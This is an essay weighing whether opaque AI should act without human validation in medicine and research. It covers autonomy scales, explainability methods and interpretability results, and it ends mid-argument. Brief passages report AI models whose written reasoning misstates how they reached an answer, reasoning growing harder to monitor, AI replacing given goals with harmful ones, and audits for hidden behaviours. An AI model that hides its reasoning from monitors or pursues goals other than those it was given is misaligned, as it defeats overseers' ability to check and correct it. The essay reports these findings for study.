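# Should AI act on its own when no one fully understands how it works? The case for human validation in medicine and science

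## The claim, its premises and the degrees of autonomy

Doctors and scientists now use artificial intelligence (AI) to suggest diagnoses, work out drug doses, plan experiments and draft papers. Most recent systems are neural networks, programs that learn from data by adjusting very large sets of numbers. An engineer can read all these numbers and still not understand how the network gets from a patient's record to a recommended dose. This is called opacity. Because of it, many physicians, ethicists and AI researchers hold that such a system should not act on its own in medicine or research, and that a qualified person should check its output first. Their opponents answer that people also make mistakes, that checking takes time patients may not have, and that a long record of good results should count in a system's favour. The two sides disagree about how much autonomy to allow, which is the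 extent to which an AI's output takes effect without a person agreeing to that particular output.

Insulin dosing is a clinical example. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared UpDoc, a system that gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. As the physician Rajiva Gupta describes it in *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* in the Hindustan Times, clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system then instructs the patient, withholds advice, or directs the patient to seek help. A similar product could draft each dose for a nurse or doctor to approve before the patient sees it. The dose might well be identical, but a qualified person would have checked it first.

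*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* describes an imagined laboratory project in the near future. A scientist gives the project to a "chief" AI agent, meaning software that plans and carries out the steps towards a goal. Two weeks later, the agent has directed other agents and robots through the experiments, hired a few people for tasks the robots cannot do, analysed the data and drafted a paper. The scientist reads the draft, revises it and tells the agent to submit it to a journal. As far as the story goes, the agent needed a person's approval only for the paper, so it had a great deal of autonomy over its experiments and very little over publication.

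### The argument in five premises

Put in full, the argument for a human check runs as follows.

1. No one fully understands how the system produces its outputs.
2. Without that understanding, good past results do not show how it will do in the next case.
3. Errors in care or research can do serious harm, and someone must answer for them.
4. A qualified person who checks the output catches enough of the errors.
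5. The checking is worth its delay and cost.

Therefore outputs should not take effect until a person has validated them.

Premises 1 and 2 concern what anyone can know about the system. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026), a systematic review of 134 studies, raises both concerns in explaining why oversight has become essential: neural networks are opaque, and they are vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the cases developers tested a system on and the cases it now handles. A person can accept premise 1 but deny premise 2 if they think enough testing can establish how often a system is right, even if nobody can explain it.

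Premise 3 combines two concerns, harm and responsibility. A system that almost never erred would do little harm, but the question of who is responsible for its rare errors would remain. Some of the firmest opponents of autonomy rely mainly on the concern about responsibility.

The remedy depends on premises 4 and 5. If people are poor at catching an AI's errors, premises 1 to 3 may still be a reason not to use the system, or to look for another safeguard, but they are no longer a reason to have a person review its output. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, a paper on the committees that approve research on people, animals and hazardous biological materials, insists that humans stay in charge but also warns that human involvement does not always guarantee quality or safety.

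Premise 5 is a comparison, so whether it holds depends on what the patient would otherwise get. *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) argues that cost and doctor shortages leave most Americans choosing between AI and nothing, rather than between AI and a trusted family doctor. The emergency physician who wrote it had recently joined an AI company and has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the patients described (a diabetic who has not seen a specialist for months, people who run out of an essential medicine and cannot get a refill) are familiar in any emergency room. For them, a rule that every output must wait for a clinician may mean no output at all.

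The conclusion is also ambiguous, because human validation can mean that a qualified person checks each output or only a sample. Read strictly, the conclusion requires a check of every output. If a sample is enough, most outputs take effect without anyone checking them, and the claim is then about how thoroughly people have examined the system as a whole.

### Three versions of the claim

People who accept the conclusion disagree about how long it should hold. Some would forbid autonomy permanently, some until people understand the system, and some until there is evidence that it is safe.

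*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defends a permanent ban. It rejects the suggestion that the ban could lapse after some period, because some of its arguments would still apply. One is that an AI might replace the goal people gave it with a harmful one. Another is that systems trained on human data pick up human bias and deception, which persist in people too. The ban is narrower than the title may suggest, because the paper defines a "fully autonomous" system as one that can develop its own objectives and lacks responsible human oversight. Adewumi and colleagues state that they do not oppose autonomous AI short of that. A program that pursues a blood-sugar target set by a clinician would seem to fall outside the ban.

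Becker's Hospital Review's *Beyond the Exam* proposes "ethical redlines", areas of clinical decision-making that must remain under human authority however capable the AI proves to be. It argues that a system might perform like a physician and still be impossible to hold accountable as one. The paper on research committees is equally firm that AI should not make the final decision on an application, even where the risks are minimal. Both positions rely on the second half of premise 3. Opacity hardly matters to them, and better accuracy figures would not change their supporters' minds, so a challenge to this version of the claim has to address responsibility.

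Premises 1 and 2 lead most directly to a ban that lasts until people understand the system, but it is harder to find someone who holds exactly that view. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body of US physicians, comes close. According to Healthcare News' *AMA Adopts Policy Aimed at Ensuring Transparency in AI Tools*, its policy calls for clinical AI tools to give explanations that physicians and other qualified people can interpret and act on. AMA's *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* adds that independent third parties, rather than the developer, should judge whether an algorithm is explainable. But in the same policy, the AMA warns against treating explainability as a substitute for randomised trials and other tests of safety and efficacy. The explanation it wants is also modest, since a tool might give a usable reason for one output while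 most of its workings stay obscure.

The third version, a ban until there is evidence of safety, has the most institutional support. On October 13, 2026, the AMA released a framework for AI that performs clinical functions. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence" and kept through continued performance. A clinic following the framework would identify what the AI does and for which patients, check the evidence that it can do this and what happens if it fails, define what it may do and under whose oversight, and assign responsibility for the outcome. The framework is not binding. The AMA has also adopted the position, announced in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, that an AI cannot be licensed as a physician, and that rule looks permanent.

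A month later the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main US public health insurance programmes, published a roadmap of its own. The National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* (2026) describes a phased plan that starts with low-risk uses and holds AI to a "better than today" standard, which compares it with current care, including that care's failures. The National Law Review takes this standard, together with the roadmap's emphasis on monitoring after release, as a sign that CMS may support early adoption while some risks remain. The AMA and CMS both make autonomy depend on evidence, but they seem likely to disagree about how much is needed before release.

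In science, *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* also argues for graded autonomy rather than a blanket policy. It expects that researchers may soon rely on AI strategies they do not fully understand and judge them by their empirical results, which would mean giving up premise 2 in at least some fields. The developers of *OpenScientist*, an AI system for biomedical research, are more cautious. Adversarial tests exposed weaknesses in their system, and they call for continued expert oversight, especially where it interprets mechanisms and causes.

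### Does risk rise with the control people cede?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make the most cited general argument against autonomy, which is that risk to people grows with how much control they hand to an AI agent. This argument does not start from opacity. They collected descriptions of agents from marketing material, industry surveys, case studies and research, listed fourteen values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and judged how the benefits and risks for each value change as an agent gains autonomy.

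Their scale of autonomy has five levels, based on who controls how a program runs. At the first level, the model's output has no influence on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program. At the third, it picks a tool and the inputs for it, and at the fourth, it decides which step to take and whether to continue. At the fifth, it can write and run new code beyond the constraints that its developers set in advance. They call only this last kind of system "fully autonomous".

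The argument that risk rises along this scale rests largely on two mechanisms. First, errors compound. A language model that gets a fact wrong in conversation produces a wrong sentence. If it can use tools, the same mistake may lead it to choose the wrong tool, and if it takes many steps, the later ones build on the error. Second, guardrails become less effective. People can set limits only on processes they foresee, and an agent that writes its own code can create ones they did not foresee. At the four lower levels, developers still control which code the agent can reach, so they can, for instance, block it from communicating with outside parties.

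This argument is plausible, but it rests on examples and reasoning about how such systems work. Mitchell and colleagues do not measure how much harm occurred at each level of autonomy, and they find that for several values, including efficiency and helpfulness, the benefits grow with autonomy too. They conclude that partly autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit, and that full autonomy has no clear benefit of its own. They close with a false alarm from 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Human checking worked in that case, but the people involved had a separate source to check against, which a doctor looking at a single AI recommendation may lack.

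Supporters of full autonomy object that handing control to AI can also remove human error. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this objection, and they grant elsewhere that software does not vary with mood, hunger or lack of sleep. They reply that humans should always keep some control, but this repeats their position without comparing human error with AI error. The comparison matters because the risk from the AI could rise while the total risk to the patient falls.

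A little arithmetic makes the objection precise. Suppose the AI errs in a fraction *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a fraction *c* of those errors, and also wrongly overrules a fraction *w* of the outputs that were right. After review, the error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

and review lowers the error rate only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. Take invented numbers: the reviewer corrects 60% of errors and wrongly overrules 2% of correct outputs. If the AI errs in 10% of cases, review brings the error rate down to 5.8%. If the AI errs in 2% of cases, the same reviewer, just as careful, pushes it up to about 2.8%. The better the AI, the more a reviewer's own mistakes count. The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they are not, and a reviewer who stops the few fatal ones could be worth having even at the price of more trivial ones. It does show that premise 4 has to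 cover the errors that reviewers introduce as well as those they catch.

Some physicians and investors think medicine is heading for a point where human review makes results worse. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* quotes a viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA by University of Pennsylvania researchers, the chief executive of Curai Health and the founder of the investment firm Khosla Ventures. They predict that in the cognitive parts of medicine AI alone will probably do better than physicians alone or physicians working with AI, and that the gap will widen as AI improves and physicians lose skills through relying on it. Some of them have a financial interest in the field, and they expect AI to be ready by 2030 only for "maybe many" workflows. If their prediction came true for some task, premise 4 would fail for that task, and any remaining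 case for a human check would have to rest on accountability.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the debate uses three terms for the person's role. With a human in the loop, nothing takes effect until a person has approved it, as when a nurse approves each insulin dose. With a human on the loop, the AI acts while a person watches and can stop or reverse what it does. A nurse might see the doses on a screen as patients receive them and be able to halt the system. With the human out of the loop, the AI acts and nobody is watching in time to intervene, as when nobody looks at the doses until the next appointment.

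Lazaros and colleagues distinguish "in" from "on" the loop in much the same way, and they describe monitoring in the on-the-loop arrangement as optional. A system classed as on-the-loop can thus run with no human in or on the loop whenever the person monitoring it is busy elsewhere. They also report a category called human over the loop, in which people set the goals and constraints. UpDoc's clinicians do this when they choose targets and limits, so a system can have people over the loop without anyone approving individual outputs. Lazaros and colleagues say that high-stakes uses usually call for a human in or over the loop, which is a weaker requirement than the one in the five-premise argument.

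"Human in the loop" can also mean, as Lazaros and colleagues themselves use it, any design in which human input affects how people develop, deploy, supervise or govern an AI. A hospital could truthfully claim to have a human in the loop in that sense even if no one approved any of the AI's outputs.

### Five clinical levels, from A0 to A4

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a finer scale for medicine, with five levels of clinical autonomy. It was published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* on November 24, 2026. The examples in the table come from other sources.

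| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Presents information | A display of a kidney patient's results over time |
| A1: advisory decision support | Recommends or warns | A warning about a drug interaction |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that a person must release | A filled-in set of orders awaiting a doctor's approval |
| A3: bounded delegated action | Acts within limits, without approval of each case | Insulin doses within a clinician's limits |
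| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts as it goes | Independent management of heart failure |

Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, envisage software that keeps a continuous record of a patient's laboratory values, medicines and dialysis data. The A0 display would be a small part of this software. The full agent would also plan and propose actions, so it belongs higher on the scale. At A1 the doctor still has to do everything that follows from the AI's advice. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) describes two common arrangements, both of which leave the decision to the clinician. The clinician either reviews the case before seeing the AI's output or has the output available from the start.

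Order sets, the bundles of tests and treatments that a doctor requests together, show the difference between A2 and A3. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* treats drafting an order set for approval and placing the order autonomously as different levels of agency, and recommends human oversight before actions that are irreversible or have grave consequences. Hospitals already have software at both levels. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* mentions a product from the medical-records company Epic that fills in order sets, and agents that submit decisions about insurance cover without a manual trigger.

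UpDoc fits A3 because clinicians set the bounds but don't approve each instruction before it goes out. A person still acts on each output, because the patient has to take the dose, but the patient usually can't judge whether the dose is right. A4 is so far more ambition than practice. In April 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times article, the federal government was soliciting proposals for AI that would independently manage heart failure, where only 1% of patients receive the recommended medication and more than half die within five years.

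Liu and Liu stress two boundaries. The step from A1 to A2 crosses what they call the action-enablement boundary. Beyond it, the AI moves from advising to preparing something executable, such as an order that needs only a click, and a person must give explicit and informed authorisation for each case before release. A doctor who clicks through fifty prepared orders without reading them has authorised each one, but arguably the authorisation was not informed. The step from A2 to A3 crosses the delegation boundary, beyond which the AI may act without anyone authorising the individual case at the time. Staged release, as in Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, is a plan for crossing that boundary gradually.

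Liu and Liu apply the levels to a task and an action within a workflow, not to a product. The same software might be at A3 for renewing a routine prescription and at A1 for starting a new drug. For each permitted action, they want a written record of what the AI may do and under which conditions, together with a safety case, which is an argument linking the permission to evidence from the place where the AI is used. They do not treat a higher level as progress in itself, and A1 or A2 may remain the right setting indefinitely. Placing a system on the scale does not show that it is safe. They leave it to others to test whether different assessors would give the same system the same level.

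Adewumi and colleagues take their scale from a 1990 model by Zeigler, which runs from achieving set objectives, through adapting to a changing environment, to developing new objectives. They also note a six-level scale for vehicles, in which the top level needs no supervision by a driver. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* places the critical transition where AI moves from giving advice to carrying out delegated tasks, close to Liu and Liu's delegation boundary.

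Read strictly, the five-premise argument allows autonomy no higher than A2 on the clinical gradient. Supporters of the evidence version would let that limit rise task by task, and defenders of redlines would fix it permanently for some decisions. Mitchell and colleagues' scale measures control over a program's code rather than a person's agreement to an output, so its levels don't correspond to those of the clinical gradient. A dosing program that runs fixed code can act at A3 but be well below the top of their scale, while a research agent that writes its own analysis code is at the top even if a scientist approves every result before anyone uses it. Their case against full autonomy could therefore be entirely right without settling whether a clinician should approve each insulin dose.

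## What it would take to understand an AI system fully

Premise 1 of the argument is that no one fully understands how the system produces its outputs. Whether that is true depends on what counts as understanding, and people use the word for at least four things. For a neural network that reads chest X-rays, an engineer may know the code and the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A researcher may know the algorithm the trained network carries out using those numbers, which might involve comparing the two lungs or looking for a certain texture. A radiologist may know why the network flagged a particular patient. A hospital may know when the network will fail, for instance on images from a portable scanner.

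Developers know a model's code and weights, but according to *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, published in 2023 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, researchers do not know why each artificial neuron's simple arithmetic leads to the behaviour they see. Researchers have plenty of data. The computer scientist David Bau, interviewed in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, points out that they can look at billions of signals inside a network within minutes, while neuroscientists may need five years for a handful of living neurons. The hard part is working out what information the signals hold and which of it the network uses.

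Someone can also know when a system will fail while knowing little else about it. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives a hypothetical example. A model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might come to rely on which ward a patient is in, because most of the sepsis cases in its training data came from intensive care. It would then underestimate the risk for a patient with clear symptoms on a general ward. A nurse who knew that the model relied on the ward could predict this error without understanding the model's layers or weights.

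### Opaque to whom, and why

The standard philosophical definition of opacity comes from Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, roughly those that bear on whether to believe the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was writing about simulations, but the definition fits neural networks well. It makes opacity relative to a person, so a network might be opaque to a doctor but not to its developer. It also leaves open which elements are relevant. If a doctor could know when to trust a result without knowing the network's weights, the weights may not be relevant to the doctor.

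In *How the machine 'thinks'*, Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguishes three causes of opacity. A company or government may keep the system secret. The people affected may lack the training to read code. Or the system's scale and the way machine learning works may prevent even an expert with full access from matching its mathematics to human reasoning. Disclosure addresses the first cause and education the second, but neither addresses the third, which is the one Premise 1 concerns. Hospitals often have to deal with all three.

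Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. A scientist hunting for a bug may need run transparency, because a fault in one machine or data file will not show up in the algorithm. Each kind can help someone find out when a system will fail, but none is the same as knowing when it will.

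### Four hard cases

**A linear score with thousands of inputs** has the form *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, where each *x* is a fact about the patient and each *w* is a fixed weight. The algorithm fits on one line, and each input contributes exactly *wx* to a patient's score. By Creel's definitions, the score is about as transparent as software can be. But no doctor can keep 5,000 weights in mind, so if all of them are relevant, the score is opaque to doctors by Humphreys' definition.

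A widely used sepsis score from Epic shows how easily people confuse the causes of opacity. Evan Hackstadt, a computer science student and ethics intern at Santa Clara University, treats it as a black-box failure in *Beyond Explainability* (2026). He recounts an investigation that found the model took a shortcut, predicting sepsis from signs that the clinician already suspected it, such as an order for a diagnostic test. But *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong and colleagues, 2021), which tested the score at a Michigan hospital system, describes it as a penalised logistic regression, a linear score converted into a probability. The main obstacle to outside scrutiny was secrecy. Wong and colleagues compared the score's alerts with what happened to patients and found that it missed about two-thirds of those who developed sepsis.

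An engineer can inspect every weight in a deep network that reads scans but cannot state the algorithm it uses. The network may flag a scan as cancer without providing a clear rationale, as AHRQ notes. Premise 1 fits this case best.

Some language models write out their reasoning, but that text is another output of the same network and may not match the computation behind the answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one. The same research found that Claude chose the word "rabbit" to end a rhyming line before it began writing the line, as TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports.

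Written reasoning is still useful evidence, but it may be getting less complete. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the insides of networks, reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey (2026) also reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

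Van den Bruel and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, studied 3,890 children in Belgian primary care. Sometimes a doctor judged on examination that a child was not seriously ill but still felt that something was wrong. The proportion of children who prompted this feeling was about 25 times as high among those who turned out to have a serious infection as among those who did not. Acting on it could have caught two of six missed cases, but would also have raised 44 false alarms. The doctors could not fully explain their own judgement, and nobody can read the connections in a brain as they can read an AI model's weights.

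The clinician poses a difficulty for premise 1, because if opacity alone disqualified a decision-maker, it would also disqualify the person meant to do the validating. A defender of the argument can reply that colleagues know a good deal about how doctors go wrong, because doctors share a training and a biology, and that colleagues can question a doctor and get a partly useful answer. That seems right to me, but it is about knowing when someone fails rather than fully understanding how they work.

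### How heat maps and similar explanations work

Developers often attach an explanation to an opaque model after the fact. A network that reads X-rays, for example, turns the pixel values *x*₁, *x*₂, … into a score *S* for pneumonia. The simplest method for images computes ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ for each pixel, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and colours the pixels where this rate is largest. Grad-CAM, a common method in medical imaging, instead uses one of the network's late layers, which holds a set of coarse grids, each recording where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly the pneumonia score depends on it, adds the grids up, drops the negative values and stretches the result over the X-ray.

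LIME and SHAP are two common methods for explaining predictions from tables of patient data. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model near that case. SHAP divides the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. If the average risk is 10% and this patient's is 30%, SHAP might assign 12 percentage points to blood pressure, 11 to age and −3 to temperature. Each share is the average change in the prediction when the software adds that input to different combinations of the others.

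These methods all compute something real about the model, but their critics doubt that it amounts to the model's reasons. Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because a perfectly faithful one would equal the original model and nobody would need the original. This doesn't quite follow, since a summary can leave things out without being false, as a street map does. But people who use a street map know roughly what it omits, while a doctor looking at a heat map usually doesn't. Rudin also shows heat maps for a photograph of a husky, in which the evidence for "husky" looks almost the same as the evidence for "flute".

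Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that even a faithful heat map shows only where the network was sensitive, not what it responded to there. If the bright area covers part of a lung and the edge of the heart, the network may have responded to fluid, to the outline of the heart or to something no radiologist would consider relevant. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume it was what a doctor would have noticed. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) object to methods that fit a second, simpler model to the first one's outputs. The second model's rationale may not be what caused the prediction, so it gives the doctor a false sense of understanding.

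Some of these methods are worse than others. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers and drew the heat maps again. With some methods the maps hardly changed, so they could not have shown what the network had learned. Grad-CAM's maps did change. Hackstadt's statement that such maps are often completely independent of the model is therefore true of some methods but too strong for others. Hackstadt also cites a 2025 meta-analysis of explanation methods in medical imaging, which found low fidelity and inconsistent results when the images were noisy.

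Rudin proposes using models that people can read from the start. The best evidence for this approach may be a pneumonia model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana and colleagues. The model learned that asthma *lowers* a patient's risk of dying, which was true in the hospital records because patients with asthma went straight to intensive care and did better. The rule would have passed an accuracy test on the same hospitals' records, but a doctor reading the model can spot it and remove it. Hackstadt cites research finding that readable models lose little or no accuracy in clinical settings. That is easier to believe for laboratory values than for scans, where a single pixel means nothing by itself.

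### Do explanations help clinicians spot errors?

An imperfect explanation would still be useful if it helped a doctor notice that the AI was wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) is the most direct test of this. The researchers gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions came from models that had been deliberately biased, for instance to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI, and the biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw heat maps, which could have revealed that the model was relying on the wrong features, their accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline. The small difference between the two results could have been due to chance.

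A 2025 test had a similar outcome, though it measured overall accuracy rather than the detection of planted errors. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked clinicians to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Seeing the AI's prediction cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding an explanation lowered it to 14.3, but this further improvement was not statistically significant, and some clinicians did worse with the explanation than without it.

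Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), a group of eye doctors and airline safety staff, warn in their review *Flight rules for clinical AI* that overly detailed or poorly calibrated explanations can make outcomes worse by encouraging unwarranted trust. Such trust is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. On this evidence, a hospital that adds heat maps to an opaque system should not assume its doctors will catch more of the system's mistakes.

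### Reading a network from the inside

Interpretability researchers try to find the algorithm itself. This could matter for safety because looking inside a model can reveal weaknesses that researchers can then test. *Introducing Activation Atlases*, an early success from OpenAI, mapped what an image network had learned and showed that it associated woks with noodles. The researchers predicted that noodles would confuse the network, and adding some to the corner of pictures of frying pans fooled it 45% of the time.

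Progress beyond such examples was slow, because single neurons seemed to respond to mixtures of unrelated things. One neuron in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that individual neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that represent the first network's activity as a longer list of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that the results were disappointing, because different teams got different lists from the same AI, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might also be active on text unrelated to religion.

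In 2026 several groups returned to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and used them to trace the circuits behind a model's behaviour (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped to establish the older view, argued that it rested on a misreading. In this account, the cat-and-car neuron responds to V shapes, which a cat's face and the front of a car share. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says the exact figure depends on what counts as one job.

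In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it studied. The rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison, which still shows a large change. For GPT-2 XL, the older model from the 2023 project, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of neurons have one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500.

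Two November studies tested the idea more rigorously. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. A second model, given only the description, predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. Replacing a switched-off neuron with a simulation based on its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage.

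In Anthropic's study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for example, adds the name "John" when a text is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it is about the Gospel writer. Its contribution is the same in both contexts, though they would seem unrelated to someone who ignored the output. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

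Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay does not significantly change the big picture and defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The Hindustan Times reports Nanda's deeper worry that a neuron with a harmless meaning could have a harmful role when it fires together with another. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which make about 47 billion pairs, and a behaviour may involve far more than two neurons. A complete list of what each neuron means would therefore not fully explain the algorithm.

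These results are far from giving a hospital a usable safeguard. None of these studies produced a list of the patients for whom a diagnostic network will fail, or a dependable reason for one insulin dose. A hospital that uses a commercial model often cannot see the weights. A laboratory with an open model can do more. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models, so a laboratory might use them to look for a shortcut before it trusts a result. But the same paper reports that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Finding one flaw also does not rule out others.

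The companies' teams have moved away from full understanding as their main goal. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has shifted over the past year towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Premise 1 is still true if it means that nobody can state the whole algorithm of a large network, but researchers can now read the parts. Anyone who wants to forbid autonomy only until people understand the system may have to change their position.

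### The pilot's standard

Airlines rely on a more modest kind of understanding. Ong and colleagues describe a "golden rule" that pilots must understand what the automation is doing at all times. A pilot who loses that understanding must reduce the level of automation step by step, or disengage it entirely, and fly manually until the situation is clear again. Pilots also may not use automatic landing systems outside their certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind. Ong and colleagues want clinicians to have a similar "operational understanding" of AI. Clinicians would know what the system is for, what it relies on and when to disengage it, without needing to know the inner workings of a neural network.

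The crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco in 2013 shows that understanding a system while using it differs from technical knowledge of it. The pilots relied on the auto-throttle to control their airspeed and did not realise that they had set it up so that it no longer did. Engineers could have explained every part of the auto-throttle, but by Humphreys' definition it was opaque to the pilots at the time, and the passengers depended on the pilots' understanding.

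An insulin-dosing program could meet the same standard if its users knew a few facts: which patients it had been tested on, which readings it uses, what happens when a reading is missing or old, and which results mean that a nurse should take over. Anaesthetists already work this way with closed-loop systems, which adjust drugs automatically. According to Ong and colleagues, anaesthetists must know the systems' operating limits and switch to manual control when a patient drifts outside the expected range.

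Applying the standard to medicine raises two difficulties. First, Ong and colleagues suggest that clinicians could get their operational understanding partly from highlighted pixels or a list of the factors behind a risk score, but Rudin, Ghassemi and others criticise these kinds of explanation. Tested limits would be a sounder basis for that understanding. Second, a doctor may have no instrument that shows when a patient falls outside the range an AI can handle, whereas a pilot can measure the crosswind before landing. This problem is worst with language models, which accept almost any question and can give wrong answers in a confident tone. Ong and colleagues consider it an open question whether engineers can make generative AI stay within clear limits and indicate how uncertain its answers are.

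Even so, operational understanding is the standard the five-premise argument needs. Developers already know the code and weights, but this doesn't tell them when the system will err, so that standard is too weak. Requiring knowledge of the whole algorithm would be too strict, because nobody has comparable knowledge of the clinician who would do the checking, or of some of the drugs that clinician prescribes. (Scientists may have a separate reason to want such knowledge, if research aims partly at understanding.) Knowing why the system gave a particular output would help a reviewer, but today's explanations do not reliably show this. The next patient's care depends on whether the people in charge know the conditions under which the system fails and can tell when those conditions hold.

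Premise 1 should therefore be that the people who use and oversee the system do not know well enough when it will fail. This has to be judged separately for each system. It may be false of a narrow dosing program with tested limits, and it is probably true of a general language model that gives medical advice on any subject. The argument then depends much more on premise 2, because most of what anyone knows about when an opaque system fails comes from its past results.

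## Whether tested reliability can stand in for understanding

According to premise 2, good past results do not show how a system will perform in the next case unless someone understands how it works. Doctors have never applied this rule to drugs. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism remains uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used these examples to argue that medicine should judge AI as it judges drugs, by how well it performs in careful tests.

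### The argument from drugs

London reasons in five steps.

1. Medicine's knowledge of causes is patchy, so doctors often cannot explain why a treatment works.
2. Plausible explanations have often misled them.
3. A randomised trial can show that a treatment works even if the theory behind it is wrong or missing.
4. Opaque AI resembles such a treatment, because it relies on associations in data that no one has derived from a theory.
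5. Careful testing can therefore justify relying on it too, for the tasks that the tests covered.

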